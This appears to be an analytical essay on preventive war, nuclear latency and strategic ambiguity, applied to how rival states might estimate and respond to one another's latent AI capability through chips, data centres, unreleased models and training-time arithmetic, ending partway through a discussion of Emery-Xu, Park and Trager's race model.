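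Whether a big power does better with ambiguity or inspections depends largely on what the small power's arms programme costs. If it is very expensive, the small power won't arm even if inspectors would reveal that it had, so the big power loses nothing by insisting on inspections. If it is cheap, the small power will probably arm with or without inspections, and opportunists would like to know when the programme has failed. Ambiguity is better for every type of big power only when the cost lies in between. Doves and hawks never gain from inspections, because the findings wouldn't change what they do.

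Baliga and Sjöström also let the big power send a message before the small power decides whether to arm. For some costs there is an equilibrium in which certain opportunists send a tough message, which amounts to demanding inspections. The small power responds by trying to arm and showing any weapons it gets. Doves and hawks both send a conciliatory message, and the small power arms less often. If hawks are too common, the small power stops believing conciliatory messages and the equilibrium breaks down. The demand for inspections comes only from leaders who would attack if the inspectors found nothing, so an unarmed state has good reason to resent it.

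### Attacking a rival that is about to grow stronger

War is costly, so two states that foresaw its outcome should both prefer a settlement on similar terms. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) argues that essentially two things could stop rational governments from finding one: private information and an inability to make binding commitments.

A state knows its own strength and resolve better than its rivals do, and it often has a reason to misrepresent them. Before the war of 1904 between Japan and Russia, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff thought his side had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once, and Japan had much better intelligence than Russia. Fearon argues that Japan could not have corrected the Russians' estimate, because they had no reason to believe an announcement and a convincing explanation would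 have revealed how Japan planned to win.

Commitment problems can cause war even without uncertainty. Suppose a declining state and a rising state share something worth 1 a year, and each values next year at 90% of this year, so owning all of it forever is worth 10. The declining state would have a 70% chance of winning a war today. War would do it damage worth 2, so fighting now is worth 7 − 2 = 5. From next year its chance will be only 40%, and fighting will be worth 4 − 2 = 2. The rising state will then offer terms worth exactly 2, because its opponent could get no more by fighting. Peace today is therefore worth at most 2.8 to the declining state (all of this year's 1 plus 90% of 2), so it attacks. If its chance fell only to 65%, peace would be worth up to 5.05, and a peaceful deal would be possible.

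The rising state would promise to stay moderate, since it doesn't want a war while it is weak, but nothing could hold it to the promise later. In general, the declining state attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². Here p₁ and p₂ are the rival's chances of winning now and later, δ is the weight each state puts on next year, and c is the harm war does to the declining state. Fearon stresses that the declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later, because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime. A rising state can sometimes avoid war by giving up part of its new strength, and Iran's acceptance of limits on its uranium in 2015 fits that description. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's causes of war to a race for AI and considers the commitment problem the more dangerous.

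Fearon doubts that fear of decline often causes war by itself. In July 1914 German leaders worried about Russia's growing power, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. He thinks the fear made them more willing to run a risk that had other causes.

### Programmes that rivals see imperfectly

In Fearon's calculation the rising state grows stronger whatever it does. A weapons programme is a choice, and *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) found that this changes the result. In its model a state decides whether to invest in a large increase in its power, and its rival may or may not notice. If the rival always notices, it can threaten to attack before the investment makes the state stronger, so the state does not invest and the two stay at peace. If the rival may miss the investment, the state is tempted to build in secret and present its rival with a finished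 weapon. The rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

Debs and Monteiro find that openness stops a state from arming, while Baliga and Sjöström find that it can drive a state to arm. Much of the difference comes from when the rival can observe the programme. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, inspectors come after the programme has succeeded or failed, when a successful one already has its weapons. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the rival can see the investment itself and strike before the weapons are ready. The models also differ over what happens to a state that is plainly unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström's opportunist attacks it because it is weak, whereas Debs and Monteiro's rival has no reason to fight if no shift in power is coming. Openness should therefore help a state whose rivals mainly fear what it might build, and endanger a state whose rivals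 want to attack it in any case.

In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) leave out the decision to arm and treat the arrival of a new weapon as partly a matter of luck. Two states bargain while each has some known chance of obtaining the weapon in every period. War is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, likely and lasting. Because governments act on the shift they expect, they may fight to prevent one that would never have happened, or fail to act before one that does. In June 1946 President Harry Truman wrote a note to himself about dropping an atomic bomb on Stalin, but he did not try to stop the Soviet programme, which tested its first bomb three years later. Bas and Coe attribute this partly to an American belief that the Soviet Union would need much longer.

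*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* sets out Bas and Coe's later model (2016), which adds a rival that watches a programme but cannot see it clearly. The programme has to pass through two stages before it produces a weapon, and the rival occasionally gets a reliable report of the programme's current stage. In the cases Bas and Coe focus on, the rival attacks immediately if a report shows that the programme has reached the second stage. Without a report, the rival has to estimate how far the programme has got.

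Suppose that in each period a programme in the first stage has a 20% chance of reaching the second, and one in the second stage has a 10% chance of producing a weapon. The rival's last report placed the programme in the first stage. Under Bas and Coe's formula, the rival's estimate of the chance that the programme has reached the second stage should be 18% after one period without news, 32% after two, 43% after three and 52% after four. If the rival prefers to attack once the chance exceeds 40%, it attacks after the third period. There is a 57% chance that the programme is still in the first stage, in which case the war is a mistake, even though the rival reasoned correctly from what it knew.

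A lack of news is less alarming if the first stage is slow and the second quick. With a 10% chance of completing the first stage in each period and a 30% chance of completing the second, the estimate never rises above 26%, so a rival with the same 40% threshold would never attack. The estimate stays low because a state that had reached the second stage would probably have finished already, and the model assumes that everyone learns of a finished weapon at once. That assumption is doubtful, since South Africa completed its first device in 1979 and other governments had no proof of it until 1993.

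Bas and Coe find that the progress of nuclear programmes, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain most dealings between states seeking the bomb and those that might attack them. They also conclude that slowing a programme or monitoring it better may encourage proliferation. Their work on negotiated deals suggests a reason. They argue that a deal is possible only if costly conflict would follow without one, and a government that monitors a programme well may feel able to let it run. They expect deals early, when a programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. Late deals have to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early offer. This seems to conflict with Volpe's view that a state's leverage is greatest partway to a bomb.

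### Present and future weapons in one calculation

The possibility that a rival already has a weapon discourages an attack, while the possibility that it will get one encourages an attack. In a simple model, a state attacks if qD > k + pL, where q is the chance that its rival will get the weapon if left alone, D is the loss if it does, k is the cost of attacking, p is the chance that the rival already has a weapon, and L is the damage it would do in retaliation. If D is 30, k is 5 and L is 40, the state attacks when 30q > 5 + 40p.

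| Chance of a future weapon (q) | Chance of a present weapon (p) | Loss avoided (qD) | Cost of attacking (k + pL) | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 9 | 7 | Yes |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 9 | 11 | No |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 15 | 11 | Yes |
| 0.30 | 0 | 9 | 5 | Yes |
| 0.10 | 0 | 3 | 5 | No |

With q at 0.30, the attacker is deterred if p, the chance that the rival is already armed, is above 10%. If p is 15% and the attacker then discovers a new enrichment plant that raises q to 0.50, attacking becomes the better choice again. The discovery might also raise p, but p would have to pass 25% to restore deterrence. With these figures, every rise of 10 percentage points in q needs a rise of 7.5 points in p to offset it. News about a latent state's plants is usually better evidence of what it could build than of what it has, so such news will tend to provoke an attack.

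The last two rows show the effect of inspections. If inspectors prove that a state has no weapon but don't change the estimated chance that it will build one, they remove the only thing deterring the attacker. If they also show that the state is unlikely to build one, attacking is no longer worthwhile. When p is zero, this requires q to be below one in six. This explains why Saddam Hussein, say, might fear inspectors while Japan welcomes them.

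The inequality assumes that a successful attack ends the danger for good, which the bombing of Iran has not clearly done. It also counts the full benefit of attacking even if the rival is already armed and the attack comes too late. Counting that benefit only when the rival is unarmed gives 8.55 against 7 in the first row and 7.65 against 11 in the second, so the decisions don't change. The size of L matters more. If the loss from retaliation were 1,000, as it might be for a nuclear strike on a city, even a 1% chance that the rival already has a weapon would be enough to deter an attack.

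### Iraq before 2003

Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but no longer had them by the end of the decade. When Saddam Hussein told his inner circle this, he rejected a suggestion that Iraq remove all doubt about it. Baliga and Sjöström, drawing on a 2006 account of his regime, report that he thought removing the doubt would encourage his enemies to attack. His reasoning is a clear example of deterrence by doubt. The United States and its allies invaded anyway in March 2003 and found no stockpiles.

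The inequality suggests why doubt about Iraq's weapons did not deter the United States. American intelligence agencies judged in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. L was modest because the weapons Iraq might already have had were chemical and biological, and American troops carried protective suits against them. D was very large because the feared future weapons were nuclear, especially after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made Washington worry about weapons reaching terrorists. By keeping the doubt alive, Saddam also made the nuclear suspicion easier to believe.

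In 2002 the same American government that invaded Iraq the next year suspected North Korea of enriching uranium in secret and thought it might already have one or two nuclear weapons, but did not attack it. This fits the inequality, since p and L were both higher than in Iraq. But North Korea also had artillery within range of Seoul, which would have made any war terrible, so doubt about its bombs doesn't fully explain why the United States held back.

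Iraq fits the models of preventive war only in part. United Nations inspectors left in December 1998 and could send no reports for nearly four years. In the 2016 model, a rival's estimate of a state's capability can rise during such a gap. But inspectors returned in November 2002, and in March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. By the model's logic, this should have lowered the American estimate and postponed an attack, but the invasion began less than two weeks later.

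One explanation is that Washington didn't trust the inspectors, because Iraq's programme was found in 1991 to be much further along than outsiders had thought. Iraq had also destroyed many of its old weapons that year without keeping proper records, so it could not prove that its declaration was complete. A government that has benefited from doubt about its weapons will also find it hard to be believed when it tries to remove that doubt. Another explanation is the commitment problem. Even a correct finding that Iraq had no nuclear programme could not stop Saddam from starting one after the inspectors left.

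Debs and Monteiro use the invasion of Iraq to illustrate their theory, which allows for an attack without conclusive evidence. But the war doesn't refute Baliga and Sjöström. If the American government would have attacked even an armed Iraq, it was a hawk in their terms, and no amount of doubt about Iraq's weapons could have stopped it.

### What the models leave out

States in these models can be uncertain, but they draw correct conclusions from the evidence they have, which real governments don't always do. *War and Chance* (Friedman 2019) lists Iraq among the American misjudgements of recent decades because experts overestimated the chance that Saddam was pursuing weapons of mass destruction in 2003. In the inequality, their q was too high. Fearon notes that rational leaders should become less confident of victory when an opponent refuses to back down, since the refusal suggests strength,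 but he knew of no clear case in which leaders had reasoned this way. He suspects that limits on human reasoning may matter more than secrecy when governments disagree about who is stronger.

Uncertainty can also make governments more cautious. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities and keep revising their estimates. Commitment problems still cause some wars, but fewer than in older models that assume states foresee these shifts perfectly. A government that expects to know more later has a reason to wait, unless waiting would end its chance to act.

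The models also leave out domestic politics, because they treat each state as a single decision-maker. Fearon sets aside cases in which leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, although he thinks such cases are very important. Doubt about whether Saddam still had chemical weapons could also help keep Iraqis from rebelling, since he had used them against Iraqi Kurds in 1988.

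Most of the models also have only two players. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* describes a state with two possible enemies, one inclined to attack if the state is weak and the other inclined to strike first if it is becoming strong. Ambiguity can then be the state's best choice, depending on how hawkish the enemies are and how good their intelligence is. Iraq was in roughly this position. It had fought Iran for eight years in the 1980s, and American investigators concluded after the 2003 invasion that Saddam had maintained doubt about his weapons mainly to deter Iran. Publicly reassuring the United States would have shown Iran that Iraq was weak. Iran did not attack Iraq while this doubt lasted, though there is little sign that it intended to.

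## What latent AI capability consists of and how much of it rivals can see

A state considering an attack on a rival has to judge both what the rival already has and what it could soon have. In AI, that means judging whether the rival, or a company within its reach, holds an undisclosed frontier model, and how quickly the rival could train a better one with its chips, electricity, people and methods. Outsiders can judge the second better than the first, mainly because data centres are large and give off a lot of heat. They know much less about the methods that turn computing into capability.

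### Chips, data centres and power

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so analysts estimate their number largely from what the makers earn. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing for AI, counts them in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 processors that would do the same work. In January 2026 it put the world total at more than 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months.

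This method works badly for Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, because Epoch AI has no revenue figures to start from. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that Huawei shipped 12,500 Ascend 910C chips in the first quarter of 2024, with a range of 6,250 to 25,000 that it warns against taking too literally. Epoch AI also uses customs records to estimate how many chips each country has imported, but these records are a poor guide to smuggling. Even a correct count would not show how the chips are used. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its compute without something like a rule requiring sellers to identify their customers.

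Data centres are easier to study because they have to get rid of so much heat. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts start from news reports and company announcements, then search satellite images for cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Free, low-resolution images show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. Sharper images let the analysts count and measure the fans, work out how much heat the equipment can remove, and infer how much power the computers can use. At a Google site in Omaha, they estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven cooling towers with two fans each, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

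The method also produces errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook one kind of cooling unit for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, an impossible figure for a building of that size. Epoch AI thinks its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's site for the AI developer Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computers. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, about 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute*.

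Power is an imperfect guide to compute because some chips do much more computation per watt than others. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, among the largest AI sites in China, has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), it has 170 megawatts of power, 18% as much as Colossus 2. An analyst who measured only the cooling and assumed that both sites used the same chips would overestimate Horinger's compute by a factor of about two and a half.

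Epoch AI's database is missing many sites. On 3 December 2026 Epoch estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range from 30% to 79%. Sites below about 100 megawatts are harder to find, and some larger ones reveal little in overhead images. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. In the United States, builders need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and local governments often put the documents online. Other countries publish less, and in China substations are often indoors. Chinese analysts working from public sources can therefore probably see American data centres better than American analysts can see Chinese ones.

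A drone with a thermal camera can show that a data centre is running, but not whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. Outsiders also may not know who is using it, because AI developers rent much of their compute and often keep the terms secret. Epoch AI, for example, lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and its competitor Anthropic as the user.

### People, algorithms and weights

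In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. He could draw that conclusion only because the silence was new. For years, the leading American AI companies have disclosed little about how they train their best models, so one more unpublished advance would not stand out. Outsiders can still learn a good deal about a country's AI researchers from papers, conference programmes, job advertisements and professional profiles. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, named about two hundred contributors when it described its R1 model in January 2025.

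Algorithms, in the broad sense used here, are the methods that turn compute into capability. They include the model's design, the selection of its training data, and the reinforcement learning that follows, in which developers reward the model for good answers. Satellites and customs officers can't detect any of this, and even invited evaluators have trouble assessing it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent part of 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions but omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed because it might have helped other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to put it together.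 Anthropic itself may therefore not know some of what a rival would like to know.

Model weights are harder still to track. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on Chinese chips. At one byte per parameter, the weights of such a model would take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a company sells access to a model, outsiders know the weights exist, but they can't tell how many copies there are or who has them. Anyone who steals a copy still needs enough chips to run it, so the thief's compute limits how much they can gain from it.

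### Models that nobody outside can use

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of new results in mathematics, which it credited to an unreleased internal frontier model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of work by ChatGPT Pro, one of the company's paid services. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, The Express Tribune reported in *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026).

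Mathematicians could read the proofs, and computers could check many of them, so outsiders had strong evidence of what the model could do even though they couldn't run it. But they saw only what OpenAI chose to show, as the Americans did when North Korean officials handed them a jar of plutonium. The proofs were better evidence than the plutonium because the model was already finished, while the plutonium still had to be made into a bomb. Outsiders could not tell from the proofs how capable the model was in other fields, such as finding flaws in software. If OpenAI had kept the proofs private, the public could not have learned from them that the model existed.

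Two months later Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published charts of the company's progress. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from a Chinese AI news site, identifies three unreleased models in them, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Anyone who judged the company by its products would have underestimated its capability, and could not have known by how much until Kaplan published the charts.

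An unreleased model already exists, so it isn't latent in the strict sense. It is more like South Africa's concealed nuclear devices than Japan's plutonium. Its owner may still not be ready to use it widely, since that takes chips, testing and people who know how to use it.

### How outsiders misjudged DeepSeek and Claude

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download its weights. The model performed nearly as well as the best reasoning model OpenAI sold at the time. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI needed as many chips as they had assumed.

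Some of the evidence had been public since December 2024, when DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia chips, or about eight weeks. DeepSeek put the rental cost at $5.6 million. Many commentators took this as the price of the whole project, although DeepSeek had said that it left out earlier research and experiments. Others estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 advanced chips. Both chip counts could be right, since the 2,048 chips were for a single run and the estimate covered everything the company could use. In 2026 outsiders were still trying to work out what resources DeepSeek had, and Tech Buzz China checked a leaked transcript of remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, against technical papers and supply-chain data.

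The secrecy of American companies led to a similar mistake. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations (elementary calculations, such as multiplications) in training, and that public estimates had typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply to the post points out that, because Kaplan said "most", the largest models, such as Fable, could have used more.

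Outsiders could easily have overestimated by extending past trends in training compute. Epoch AI found that the training compute of frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and put the largest known run, for Grok 4 in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At that rate, the leading runs of late 2026 would have exceeded 10²⁷. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains why the link between training compute and capability has weakened. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, took 90% to 99% of training compute, and more of it reliably produced a stronger model. Developers now also get large gains from reinforcement learning and from distillation, the training of one model on the output of another.

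In both cases outsiders overestimated how much compute a strong model needs, and so underestimated what a developer with few chips could do. A rival that estimates a state's potential from its data centres is likely to miss a small but capable programme for the same reason.

### A breakout sum for AI

An estimate of breakout time for AI divides the operations that a training run needs by the number that the chips can do in a second:

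time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved)

Suppose a training run needs 10²⁶ operations and each chip can do 10¹⁵ a second, but achieves only 40% of that because it spends time waiting for data and for other chips. Then 100,000 chips do 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and finish in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 20,000 chips, the run takes about 145 days.

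The assumed speed is low. Epoch AI rates an H100 at almost 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format that most frontier training uses, and at that speed the two times fall to about 15 and 73 days. Horinger has an estimated 81,000 H100 equivalents, a fourteenth of the compute of Colossus 2, but it could still finish the run in about 18 days if Huawei used the whole site for it and the chips achieved the same 40%. The smaller cluster, with 20,000 H100s, would also be hard to spot. It would need roughly 25 megawatts, including the servers, and Epoch AI's survey generally includes only sites of about 100 megawatts or more.

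Better algorithms shorten these times without new chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale, estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model of given ability needs a sixth as many operations after one year and a thirty-sixth after two. The table keeps the original assumption of 10¹⁵ operations a second.

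| Start of the run | Operations needed | Time on 100,000 chips | Time on 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 29 days | 145 days |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5 days | 24 days |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 19 hours | 4 days |

After a year, the smaller cluster would finish sooner than the larger one could have at the start. The same trend weakens legal thresholds. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said in December 2026 that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some capable models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. He also said that the company had recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June. At a sixfold yearly gain, about fifteen months of progress would cancel that tenfold cut.

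The sixfold rate describes the published record. A state without access to the best methods would fall behind it, and a secret programme that found a better method would do better than outsiders expected. Like the nuclear estimates, the calculation covers only one stage of the work. It counts the final run and leaves out failed experiments, data gathering and testing. By the same arithmetic, DeepSeek's eight-week run used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, but the company had already worked on earlier models for more than a year. A state with 100,000 chips that had never trained a large model could be far more than 29 days from the frontier.

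### The proposal for European AI latency

Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, propose that European governments make latency a policy. They think that competing at the frontier would cost too much, and cite an estimate of $300 billion and ten years for an independent European set of digital technologies. But they also think that a Europe which only bought and used other countries' models would have nothing to fall back on if it lost access to them. They want it to be able to produce a "good enough" model quickly in a crisis. They expect a coalition of willing countries to start, each with some national base to build on, such as the company Mistral in France or the AI Security Institute in Britain. Their plan has five elements:

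- A flagship programme, in a permanent institution, would distil and adapt the leading open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use. The example is Singapore's SEA-LION programme, which built on the American model LLaMA and the Chinese model Qwen.
- Governments would invest in specialised datasets and shared compute, so that serious pretraining could take place on European soil.
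- Europe would train and keep people who understand the whole process, from preparing data to safe deployment, and would get them working together.
- Public services would buy a certain amount of open-source AI and practise switching from one supplier to another.
- The members would agree in advance on what sets the plan in motion.

Ward-Jackson and McBride suggest that the trigger might be sudden export restrictions, a split over regulation, or a loss of access to models that critical sectors rely on. They want an equivalent of NATO's Article 5, under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all, and they expect paralysis if governments have not agreed on the thresholds beforehand. They do not say what the thresholds should be, which is the hard part. A government would have to decide, for example, whether a sharp price rise by an American supplier counts as a crisis.

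Ward-Jackson and McBride call Japan the clearest example of nuclear latency, but their plan differs from a nuclear hedge in its purpose. It insures against the loss of a service that Europe now buys from others, and a rival has little reason to attack a country for being able to replace its chatbots. The closest nuclear parallel is Narang's insurance hedging, with American companies in place of the protecting power. Ward-Jackson and McBride do expect some deterrence from the plan, which would have to come from making a cut-off pointless, since Europe would not be threatening anyone with harm. Foreign governments would therefore need to know that Europe can manage without them, so Europe would gain nothing from ambiguity.

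Ward-Jackson and McBride don't estimate how quickly Europe could produce its model. By the calculation above, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take 60 days on about 4,800 chips, so training alone need not take long. Running the model for the hospitals, banks and ministries of several countries at once could take many more chips, but Ward-Jackson and McBride discuss shared compute only for pretraining. The plan also relies on foreign companies that publish their models' weights. If those companies stopped, Europe could keep using the models it had already downloaded, but those models would gradually fall behind.

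### Where the nuclear comparison breaks

AI has no agreed threshold like the rough amount of uranium needed for a bomb, and no test that rivals can detect from a distance, as they can a nuclear explosion. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers base common limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. His figures, summarised in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), show one drawback, which is that loss does not always track capability. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but a lower score, 137 against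 149. Testing finished models directly is also becoming less reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Inspectors in South Africa used a kind of accounting in which hidden uranium would have been missing from the total. Such accounting could not reveal an extra copy of a model's weights, because copying takes nothing away from the original. An attack that destroyed a data centre would destroy chips that take a long time to replace, but the weights could survive on a drive in another city.

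Governments have usually owned or closely supervised the plants that make nuclear material, whereas five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts from the problem that the world can't see what happens inside AI companies, and their own governments may not see much more. A rival therefore has to judge what a government could make its companies do, and how fast. China might count a model as part of US capability even if American officials had no power to use it, or had never heard of it.

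Open-weight models have no nuclear counterpart. A state with enough chips can download one and run it without ever having trained a model, as if it had received fissile material without building a plant. Outsiders can test these models as thoroughly as their owners can, so there is no doubt about what the released versions can do. It is harder to know what a particular state can do, since it may have improved a downloaded model in private. A secret programme gives its owner an advantage only to the extent that it goes beyond what everyone can download.

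Commercial use provides better cover for AI than for nuclear work. Uranium enriched to 60% has few civilian uses, which is one reason Iran's stock caused such alarm. Chips used to answer customers' questions one week can train a new model the next. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. A government could divert some of the rest to a training run without constructing a new building that satellites could detect. A large stock of chips is also weak evidence of a state's intentions, because a country with a big cloud industry would have one anyway.

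AI capability also loses its value much faster than bomb material. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, and uranium-235 lasts far longer. A model keeps its abilities, but if the cost of matching it falls sixfold a year, many others will soon have the same abilities. Chips lose their value more slowly, as newer ones come out that do more work for the same electricity. Japan can stay close to a bomb for decades with the plants and material it already has. A state that wants to stay within a month of the AI frontier has to keep buying chips, hiring researchers and training models, and its rivals will find it hard to tell this apart from an attempt to take the lead.

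## Whether ambiguity about AI capability steadies or unsettles rivalry

Analysts disagree about whether uncertainty about a rival's AI makes governments more careful or more reckless. Much depends on whether a government is unsure which models its rival already has, how quickly the rival could build better ones, or what the rival plans to do with them.

### Doubt about what a rival has

Drexler (2025), in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, makes the fullest case that uncertainty about AI capability steadies the rivalry. He starts by arguing that a government can't tell who is ahead by counting chips, because its rivals do some research in secret and new algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given result. A rival may also have stolen more than anyone realises. The discovery of the Volt Typhoon operation in 2023 showed that Chinese hackers had been inside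 critical American infrastructure for years. Policymakers can't even be sure how much their own agencies know, because the agencies keep secrets from them.

Even a state that knew it was ahead could not be sure its lead would win a war. AI systems that do well in controlled tests often fail against an opponent trying to defeat them, and armies have repeatedly misjudged new weapons, from tanks in the First World War to small drones in recent conflicts. Drexler concludes that no government can be justifiably confident of winning an AI arms race, and that each would do better to look for safer strategies. The same uncertainty should discourage a first strike, through what Fuhrmann calls deterrence by doubt.

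Fearon suggests another way in which doubt could restrain states. In his essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be very good at breaking into military computer systems. Most of the contributors take AGI to mean AI that matches or surpasses people at a broad range of important tasks. A general who suspects that intruders are hiding in his own systems can't be confident that any complicated operation will work, and Fearon thinks this could be "a mild force for peace" if both sides had the same worry. It would work against peace if one side could clear out its own intruders and then disable its rival's communications.

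A state that doubts it can win may still race because it fears losing. Drexler accepts that this fear is dangerous, because a state that believes it is losing, rightly or wrongly, might see its survival at stake and consider even nuclear options. He mentions a nuclear explosion high above the sea that would wreck data centres hundreds of kilometres inland without directly killing anyone. So he thinks it could be dangerous for either side to become confident of victory, and his argument favours ambiguity only while both remain unsure.

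During the Cold War, uncertainty about Soviet missile strength did not restrain the United States. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. By 1961 US officials had learned that the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, but the United States kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

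### When knowing a rival's strength adds to the danger

The missile story comes from *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), which uses a mathematical model to examine how knowledge of a rival's capability affects safety. In the model, two states race to build a powerful and dangerous technology, such as an advanced AI system. Each state's capability is drawn at random from the same range, and each state chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit.

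The winner then uses the technology. It works with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally. A state gets 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if there is a disaster. If its rival wins without a disaster, it gets 1 − η, where η is enmity. When η is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a state as a disaster.

The state with the better performance is more likely to win, according to the formula

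P(state 1 wins) = e^(m·k₁) ÷ (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where k₁ and k₂ are the two performances and m is what Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, a 65% chance when m is 6, and a 99% chance when m is 50. Decisiveness is low when research depends heavily on luck and high when everyone knows which steps lead to success.

Emery-Xu and colleagues solve the model for cases where neither state knows any capability, even its own, where each knows only its own, and where both know both. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety then improves the chance of winning. The race in which neither state knows any capability is always at least as safe as the one in which each knows only its own. A state that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind has little idea whether cutting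 safety would help.

Knowing the rival's capability can raise or lower the chance of disaster. The table gives that chance when m is so high that the better performer always wins, calculated from the model's formulas with η at 0.9 and the stronger state's capability at 1.

| Weaker state's capability | Risk if each knows only its own capability | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 47% | 89% |
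| 0.6 | 47% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 11% |

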